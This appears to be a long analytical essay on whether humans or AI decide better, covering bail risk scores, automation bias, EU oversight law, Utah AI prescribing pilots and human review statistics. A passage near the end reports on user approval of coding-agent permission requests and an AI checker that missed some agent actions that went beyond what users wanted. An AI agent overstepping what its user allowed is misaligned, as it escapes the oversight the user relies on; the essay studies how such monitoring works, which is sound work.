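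Burnell and colleagues' sample is easier to collect and requires no guesswork about people who never took the test. Romero and colleagues' scale would allow comparisons between tests that different people took. A court or hospital would learn little about its own staff from either. If one adult in 5,000 is a radiologist, an AI system could read breast scans better than 99.9% of adults and still be worse than every radiologist. A high score for general reasoning also would not show that a system can run a trial. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot replace testing a system in the job it will do.

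### What counts as a right answer

Even a good sample of people can seem to perform badly if researchers judge them unfairly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. In 39 of these, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, for example because they relied on the AI too much. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and 3 of the 10 did so in only some versions of the experiment.

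A problem is well defined only if participants know how likely the outcomes are and how the researchers will score each choice. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, people should take one, because it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A study that scored people on whether it rained would count taking the umbrella as a mistake 70% of the time.

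Pay affects motivation too. In 14 of the 39 studies, participants earned the same however well they did. Only 7 consistently used the same scoring to reward participants and to judge them. Studies that don't do this can still show that people are more accurate with AI than without it, but they can't show that people reasoned badly, because a perfectly rational person might have made the same choices.

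The choice of questions can favor people or AI. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of several leading models had got wrong, which counts against AI, although most of the models they later tested were newer than these. They also required that at least three out of four people had answered each question correctly. People scored 80.3% on all the candidate questions but 90.8% on those in the final test. The higher figure overstates how well people do, because it comes from the same answers they used to choose the questions.

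The mix of questions also affects the gap between people and AI. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on those about logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse, so a test designer could change the gap by adding more of one kind.

Kelly and colleagues also discarded many questions for faults such as ambiguous wording. This improved the exam, but judges and doctors have to deal with ambiguous cases, and a test of clear questions shows little about how people or AI would handle those cases.

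In many tests, the "correct" answer is a human opinion. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 1,000 scans and gets 50 of them wrong. A flawless program would score 95%, while one that copied the panel's mistakes would score 100%. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of research on AI-written text, found that researchers often leave out important details of how they collected human ratings. Yet they increasingly use such ratings to check whether AI can grade other AI.

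It is better to check answers against what happened later, such as whether a biopsy found cancer. But doctors take biopsies mainly from patients they already suspect have cancer, so for many of the others, nobody knows whether they had it.

### Defendants whom nobody released

This problem is severe in courts. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can know whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are visible only for the defendants the judge released.

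Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 miss their court date. A program reads the same 100 files and would have released those 70 plus 20 of the 30 people the judge jailed. If all 20 would have come to court, the judge jailed them unnecessarily. If none would have, following the program's advice would have raised the number of missed dates from 14 to 34. The court's records are consistent with both possibilities, because the 20 were in jail and had no chance to miss a date.

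If we assume that the 20 would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and with the same criminal record, the program may seem better than it is. The judge may have jailed the 20 for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a threat one of them made in court. They would then be riskier than the released defendants we compare them to.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the New York bail study mentioned earlier, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can let the program choose 10 of them to jail and count how many of the remaining 80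 missed court. If that number is lower than for the 80 the strict judge released, the program is better than the strict judge at picking out the riskiest defendants.

This method can test a program only where the program would jail people whom a lenient judge released. If the program would release people whom even lenient judges jailed, researchers still have to estimate what would happen.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that, instead of the cut in jailing described earlier, their model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. They also found that the model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. These effects are large, but they come from a simulation in which the model's choices are final. A real court would probably give the model's output to a judge, who could ignore it.

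Ashesh Rambachan estimated in a later study that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a more modest claim than saying a program would beat judges in general.

### A randomized trial of a risk score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when judges get a risk score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history, and a formula turns it into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without payment. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the score. Random assignment lasted 30 months from 2017, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner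 and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error. One was releasing someone without bail who then got arrested again. The other was requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, which nobody can observe directly. But random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same number in each would stay out of trouble if released. Any drop in safe releases must therefore mean an equal rise in unnecessary bail:

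$$\text{change in unnecessary bail} = -\,\text{change in safe releases}$$

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 560 people who stay out of trouble and 140 who don't. With the score, the numbers are 550 and 130. The score prevented 10 bad releases and caused 10 unnecessary bail orders, so the total number of errors is the same. The researchers can work this out without knowing how anyone who had to post bail would have behaved.

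In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. The judge went against the score's recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases, and agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often after seeing the score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the score would have done without a judge. No defendant's bail had depended on the score alone, so they calculated the best and worst results it could have had that were consistent with the data. Even at best, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. It was not clearly better or worse at avoiding bad releases. Llama 3, an open language model that got the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge. Much stronger models exist now, but they too would have little information if they got only age and criminal history.

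The paper concludes that replacing the judge would make decisions less accurate. This conclusion is a little too strong, because the difference in total errors was not statistically significant for all defendants together, though it was for non-white defendants. The results are also interim and cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

A second trial, in Utah, shows that the same score can be harsher than judges in one place and more lenient in another. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges who did not see the score released only 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the score recommended this for 66%. Judges who saw the score released 24% that way. The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, so a defendant's demeanor could not have influenced them. Whether the score improved their decisions depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail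 is to defendants, and the score looks better the more weight one gives that harm.

### Why the bail studies disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation favors the machine, while the Wisconsin trial favors the judge. The studies used different tools in different places, and one mainly predicted missed court dates while the other predicted new arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether a model could choose better than judges while jailing the same number of people, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested recommendations that were harsher than the judge's own decisions.

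A made-up example shows how both results could be true of the same score. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released without bail.

| Who decides | Defendants who must post bail | Unnecessary bail | Bad releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Score, as harsh as the judge | 250 | 135 | 135 | 270 |
| Score, using its own cutoff | 450 | 280 | 80 | 360 |

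The score ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, but following its own cutoff leads to worse decisions than the judge's because too many defendants are required to post bail. The court could fix this by raising the cutoff. But better ranking would not help if judges ignored the score or followed it in the wrong cases.

The Wisconsin trial shows that one score did not help in one county, so I would not read it as evidence that judges predict better than any algorithm could. Kleinberg and colleagues' result is better evidence about what a good model could do, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted one.

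### What an average leaves out

The total in the table's last column treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Few people would agree on that. Someone who can't pay bail may lose a job, while a bad release may end with a missed court date or a serious assault. If a bad release costs 1 and an unnecessary bail order costs *c*, the judge in the example is better than the score with its own cutoff when

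$$150 + 150c < 80 + 280c$$

which is true when *c* is above about 0.54. In the Wisconsin trial, the evidence clearly favored the judge over the score alone if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a bad release. Below that it was ambiguous, and at no value tested did it favor the score. Researchers can calculate where the answer changes, but they can't determine the right value of *c*. They should therefore report both kinds of error, so that readers can apply their own.

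Averages also hide noise. Mullainathan (one of Kleinberg's co-authors) and a colleague describe noise both between judges and in the same judge from day to day. Some studies make people look better by using a group's majority answer as the human baseline. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. That baseline is fair only where three people decide together in practice.

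AI systems can be inconsistent too. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if given four versions of a question and four tries at each. The five models averaged only 86% on this measure, and small differences between them grew much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency.

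The drop is actually smaller than one would expect from random slips. A model that was right 96.9% of the time, the average for these five, and slipped at random would get all 16 right only 60% of the time:

$$0.969^{16} \approx 0.60$$

The models did better than this because their errors tended to fall on the same questions. Consistent errors are easier to guard against than occasional ones, because testers can find a question that a model always gets wrong and users can learn to avoid it.

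None of this shows that people are more consistent. At 90.8% accuracy, a person who slipped at random would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues asked each person each question only once, so nobody knows the true figure. People do repeat some of their mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people got a second try at questions they had answered wrong, and their first and second answers were moderately consistent.

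A rare but terrible error can matter more than many small ones. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such an error hardly matters when counting coffee mugs but could kill someone when deciding how many pills to give, yet it lowers an accuracy score by the same amount in both cases.

Rare errors are also hard to find. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 cases without one. Few human baselines are close to that size, so there is usually too little evidence to claim that people or AI "never" make a certain kind of mistake.

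### What a fair comparison reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they recruited them, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why. For decisions about patients, defendants or job applicants, a fair comparison should report:

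- who the people were, how many took part, what they earned for doing well, and how much their scores varied
- what each side could see and use, and how long it had
- how the researchers chose the cases, and which ones they left out
- where the correct answers came from, and how the researchers dealt with outcomes that nobody saw
- false alarms and misses separately, including a comparison in which both sides flag the same number of people
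- how often each side gives the same answer when it gets the same case again
- the worst mistakes each side made, described in enough detail to judge the harm

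## People as overseers of AI

Many people who don't want AI to decide alone would accept AI proposing a decision and a person checking it. Their objection then rests on a weaker claim about human ability. The person doesn't have to be better than AI at the whole job, but does have to sense when something is wrong. Researchers can test whether people have this skill.

A reviewer has to notice that the AI made an error, know a better answer, and have the time and power to act on it. People can fail at any of these tasks. A pharmacist may notice a strange dose without knowing what the right one would be. A clerk may know that the system wrongly refused someone's benefits but lack the authority to pay them. Modest failures also add up. Suppose that a reviewer notices 60% of errors, knows the right answer for 70% of those, and is free to act in 80% of the cases that remain:

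$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.34$$

About two-thirds of the errors get through, although the reviewer does fairly well at each task.

### What Article 14 requires

European Union law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education and the courts. Under the current text, on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

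When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 focuses more on whether overseers can notice errors and have the power to act than on whether they know a better answer. Another article partly addresses this by requiring organizations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer should catch.

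These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment were due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on August 2, 2028. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

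*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming a psychological bias in legislation. Awareness of the bias may not reduce it, since studies have found that automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

### A skill the rules take for granted

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, includes that finding in a broader case in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms, whereas most of the evidence suggests that people can't do so reliably.

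Some of the policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, which guarantees that a person is involved but not that the person improves the decision. Others rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm, but officials' overrides often make decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

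The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually includes understanding how the algorithm works. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more, even when it was wrong. He also describes London police who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the true rate.

Nearly constant agreement with an algorithm is poor evidence that a reviewer isn't really reviewing its output, though some official guidance treats it as a sign of this. If a system is right 95% of the time, an excellent reviewer will agree with it about 95% of the time, and one who disagrees more often is probably adding mistakes.

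Green also objects that oversight rules make bad algorithms look safe and shift the blame to the official who signs off. He discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

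He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it. His sources include an exception to the general pattern of failed oversight. Staff who screened child welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence still supports making the agency prove that its reviewers can do the job, as it would for any other safety measure.

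### Automation bias and fading skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow its bad advice despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka and colleagues showed the first kind in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that was supposed to alert them to important events. When it failed to, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without the computer.

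Experts make errors of commission too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

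Working with AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI, some before the centers introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so changes in workload or patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that counts on doctors to catch AI's mistakes should have them do some examinations without AI.

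### When a team beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared teams of people and AI with people alone and AI alone, across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured the differences between their scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores usually vary.

Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Some of this shortfall may be a statistical artifact, because choosing the higher scorer in a small experiment partly means choosing the luckier one.

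The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The table shows an example of each from experiments with the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

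Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People could often tell when the AI had misidentified a bird, but with hotel reviews they were guessing and had little basis for overruling it. If this is right, the compromise works worst on the tasks people are least good at, where the original objection was also weakest.

The experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers and very few of the same studies. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. The comparison with the better of the two also uses only 171 of the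 1,955 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

Teams did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This was only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a reviewer adds little by repeating work that AI does better and may add a lot by supplying something the AI lacks, such as findings from a physical examination.

### Too much trust and too little

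The same reviewer can trust AI blindly in some cases and reject it out of aversion to algorithms in others, though people who worry about oversight tend to worry about one or the other. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. People switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first judgment, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

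In 1,000 cases, the AI would correct a mistaken person about 210 times and contradict a correct person about 130 times. A reviewer who behaved like the average participant would reject 139 of the good corrections and accept 26 of the bad ones. In these 340 cases, the reviewer would be right 175 times, while the AI alone would be right 210 times.

Telling this reviewer to trust the AI more would help less than one might expect. The underlying problem is that people can barely tell its good advice from its bad advice. Researchers measure this with d′, the same statistic that Bond and DePaulo used for lies. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

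$$d' = z(0.34) - z(0.20) \approx 0.43$$

A d′ of 0.43 is better than the 0.24 people achieve when telling lies from truths, but still poor. At that level, even a reviewer with the ideal amount of trust in the AI would be right in only about 215 of the 340 cases, five more than the AI alone. To do much better, the reviewer would have to improve at recognizing wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses a reviewer incurs by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from those incurred by following it in the wrong cases. An organization needs to know which kind of loss it has, because a reminder to be more skeptical can fix only the first.

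### Reviewing an AI lie detector

Lie detection is a hard test for the compromise because people have so little skill at it. In an earlier experiment, a program classified 69% of statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes a newer study, in which 373 people each judged ten written statements about experiences such as a car accident or an operation. With each statement, they saw an AI verdict and the AI's confidence in it. The researchers had made up the verdicts to control their accuracy, which was 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

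The accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90 on its own, but only 0.76 when people gave the final verdict. With the inaccurate AI, people made no significant difference (0.57 compared with 0.54).

Participants resisted accusations in particular. When the accurate AI called a statement a lie, they moved its rating an average of 17 points toward "truthful" on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved the rating less than 3 points the other way. They also changed the AI's accusatory ratings more when it was more confident. This is partly because a rating near the end of a scale has room to move in only one direction. But the overall size of the changes didn't grow in the same way when the AI was confident that someone was telling the truth.

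The participants' changes lowered the AUC because they mixed up lies and truths that the AI had ranked correctly. If a false accusation is worse than a missed lie, that would justify demanding stronger evidence before calling anyone a liar, but it can't explain the lower AUC. Making every rating more lenient by the same amount would have kept the statements in the same order and left the AUC unchanged.

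The participants earned a flat fee and judged strangers who faced no consequences. Setionago (2026) notes in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that they also had no conversation to go on. They did not know when to overrule the AI, though a detective with a case file might, and many overestimated their ability to spot lies.

### When review adds errors

Suppose that AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct decisions. If the reviewer corrects every error caught, review fixes 20 decisions and spoils 47.5:

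$$50 - (0.40 \times 50) + (0.05 \times 950) = 77.5$$

Errors rise by more than half. The reviewer may still feel useful, because catching 20 mistakes is memorable and nobody may ever point out the roughly 47 the reviewer introduced.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *c* the share of errors the reviewer fixes. Review breaks even when the reviewer wrongly reverses this share of correct decisions:

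$$r^{*} = \frac{e\,c}{1-e} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.95} \approx 2.1\%$$

The condition gets stricter as AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The table keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 40%.

| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer fixes | Break-even rate of wrongful reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 10% |
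| 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who improved the decisions of a mediocre AI can make decisions worse once the AI is upgraded, even if the reviewer hasn't changed. Errors probably also become harder to catch, since someone who sees one mistake in every 100 decisions has less reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in five.

As with bail, though, one kind of error may do more harm than the other. A patient may die if a pharmacist misses a dangerous prescription, but only waits a day if the pharmacist stops a safe one. If each AI error does five times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the break-even rate rises from 2.1% to about 10.5%, and the reviewer in the example is worth having despite raising the number of errors. The case for review is strongest where the AI's errors are dangerous and a mistaken reversal does little harm.

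### A baseline for reviewers

The usual human baselines are unsuitable for judging people as overseers of AI. A radiologist's accuracy on fresh scans doesn't show how many of an AI system's mistakes they would catch after seeing its answer. A test of oversight should measure how many errors the reviewer fixes and how many correct decisions the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and compare the results with those from no review, a second person and another AI.

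The table does this for the same 1,000 decisions, on the assumption that a second reviewer is just like the first but judges separately, and that the two reverse a decision only when both agree to. The checking AI, also hypothetical, fixes 30% of errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of correct decisions.

| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
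| One reviewer | 20 | 47.5 | 77.5 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 8 | 2.4 | 44.4 |
| Another AI | 15 | 4.8 | 39.8 |

Two reviewers who would each do harm alone are somewhat helpful together, because they rarely spoil the same decision by chance. This works only if their judgments are independent. If the second reviewer copies the first, the number of errors rises back to 77.5. The checking AI must also be independent, because one that learned from the same data as the system it checks may miss the errors it is meant to catch, even if it looks accurate in other tests.

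The human baseline should also include how independent people's mistakes are from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which partly canceled out.

An organization can keep people's judgments independent by having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues simulated such a procedure, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. It was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The comparison somewhat favors the procedure, since it uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. As one would expect, some forms of AI advice worked better than the procedure on hotel reviews,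 which people judged barely better than chance.

Even separate judgments are not fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time.

Reviewers' time is also limited, so it matters what they look at. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this with papers submitted to an AI conference. Human judgments on three well-chosen aspects out of ten, combined with AI scores for all ten, predicted reviewers' ratings about as well as human judgments on every aspect. Human attention is more useful where people see differences between papers that the AI's scores don't reflect, and where those differences affect the outcome. The best aspects to check were not those on which AI and people differed most, because a formula can correct a constant difference,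 such as AI always scoring originality a point too high. The study used human judgments that a language model had extracted from old reviews, so it may overstate how well this would work in practice.

### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah shows how an organization might phase out review. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions after the fact until the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample.

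An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. The state medical board was worried about a lack of clinical oversight, and state officials told it that a doctor would approve every renewal in the first phase (Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026)). That phase covers 250 patients, and doctors review renewals for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

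It makes sense to start with full review and loosen it as evidence builds up, particularly for acne creams, which can do limited harm. But 100 approvals are not much evidence. Suppose that 5% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and that the doctor catches 40% of those, as in the earlier example. The doctor then has a 2% chance of catching an error with each patient, and the chance of catching none in the first 100 is

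$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

So there is about a one in eight chance that the AI would look perfect after the first stage even if one prescription in 20 were wrong. By the 500th patient, the doctors would almost certainly have detected an error rate that high. But if only one prescription in 200 were wrong, they would still have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

The change after 100 patients also limits what the doctor can do. A doctor who reviews a prescription afterwards is just as able to notice a mistake and identify the right treatment, but the patient may already be using the wrong one.

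A high approval rate could mean that the AI prescribes well or that the doctors have stopped looking closely. To tell these apart, the state could mix in some made-up patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions and count how many the doctors catch. For some real patients, it could ask another doctor to choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice. It could also check how often doctors change prescriptions that turn out to have been right. If the doctors catch few errors and wrongly change some good prescriptions, ending routine review would do patients little harm, but the same result would mean that the first stage had never protected them much.

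### Permission requests from AI agents

Far more people now oversee AI through permission requests. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, may ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests.

Like the approval rate in Utah, this figure has more than one explanation. Most requests are probably harmless, so users could approve most of them either because they read each one carefully or because they had stopped reading. If 1% of requests were harmful, the 7% that users refuse could include all of the harmful ones or none.

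Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which could be better oversight than approving every step. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

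Anthropic has also built an AI checker that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Users' 93% approval rate can't show whether they do better, because it counts both correct approvals and approvals of actions they should have refused.

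## Reasons for human decisions that do not depend on skill

A human reviewer who adds more errors than they fix is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, but people may still want a human to decide for other reasons. One way to find these reasons is to ask whether an objection to AI would still stand if AI were more accurate than people at the task.

In June 2026, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, gave reasons of both kinds for keeping human judges, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He wrote that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathize, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important." If these matter because they lead to better decisions, the objection is about skill, and a more accurate AI would overcome it. He also predicted that people will accept an adverse decision less readily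 from a machine than from a human. That objection could still apply to a more accurate AI, because people can resent a correct decision, but it would no longer apply if the public got used to AI judges.

Other people report a feeling more than a reason. Kevin Newsom, the judge who asked a language model about a trampoline, told a panel at Harvard Law School that letting AI decide the case itself has an "ick factor." Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, commented on the debate speech that Inforrm published. He agreed that humans are far more biased than AI, but added that "it doesn't feel right to be judged by a machine." He explained that people can sense countless influences on behavior that they can't name. This explanation still relies on human skill, so an AI that outperformed people would undercut it, but the feeling might remain.

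In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the argument that machines must be an improvement because human decisions are so flawed. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their point could mean that AI handles these considerations badly, or that only a person has the right to handle them. Only the second claim would still hold if AI became more accurate.

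A valid reason for keeping human decision-makers still has to be important enough to justify any extra mistakes they make. If judges decide 120 of every 1,000 cases wrongly and AI would decide 80 wrongly, keeping the judges means accepting 40 more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases.

### Someone must answer for the decision

One argument is that when a decision harms someone, a person should have to explain it and face consequences if they were careless or corrupt. Software can't be fired or imprisoned, so on this view a person must make the decision, no matter how accurate the software is.

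Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, applies this to criminal trials. She writes in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that a jury's decision "symbolizes willingness to bear accountability for imposing a punishment." She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who were afraid to do a job they thought belonged to God. Whitman suggested that requiring a unanimous verdict comforts jurors by spreading moral responsibility among twelve people. But spreading responsibility also makes each juror less answerable. Jurors don't have to give reasons, and nobody can punish them for an honest mistake.

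The best reply is that the person accountable for a decision need not be the one who makes it. An airline, for example, is accountable for its autopilot. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) describes a legal statement by a UK group he chairs. The group concluded that a business is likely to be liable under English law if its chatbot harms consumers by giving them false information. Judges, by contrast, are usually immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

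A human signature also does not guarantee that anyone is really answerable. Australian Public Law's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. A referee who disagreed with the AI would revise the ruling, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. At five minutes each, a referee could sign 96 rulings in an eight-hour day and would answer for all of them without having had time to study any. The prospect of an investigation might also discourage referees from disagreeing. It would be more honest to hold the head of the agency responsible for how well the system works.

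### The person affected should be heard

People want to tell their side to someone who can understand what the decision means for them. A hearing may therefore have value even if nothing they say changes the result. That value could justify letting a defendant speak before sentencing, which Roberts defended mainly as a way to detect sincerity.

Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, offers a reason why AI could not provide such a hearing. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports his fear that AI might one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges, so his worry doesn't depend on AI being worse. He fears that law would become unrecognizable if it lost touch with "the qualia and the intersubjectivity that created and sustained it." Qualia are the raw feelings of conscious experience, such as how pain feels. Intersubjectivity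 is, roughly, people's shared understanding of such experiences. A judge who has felt fear can understand a frightened defendant in a way that a system without feelings could not, even if the system chose better sentences.

This assumes that AI has no conscious experience, which nobody knows how to test, and that human judges use theirs. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that going before a human official can be humiliating. The official may rank people in a few minutes, air their flaws in public or dislike them. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might sometimes protect a person's dignity better.

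He is right that a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a respectful hearing. But that is also a reason to give officials more time and train them to listen. Being understood by another person may matter in itself, and neither a rushed hearing nor a machine provides that.

### A community should judge its own members

A country would not hand its criminal trials to a foreign country's courts just because those courts made fewer mistakes. When a community punishes one of its members, many people think the community itself should make the decision. Chakravarti makes this argument, saying that jurors belong to a web of relationships that includes the defendant and the victim, and that only humans can achieve "collective governance."

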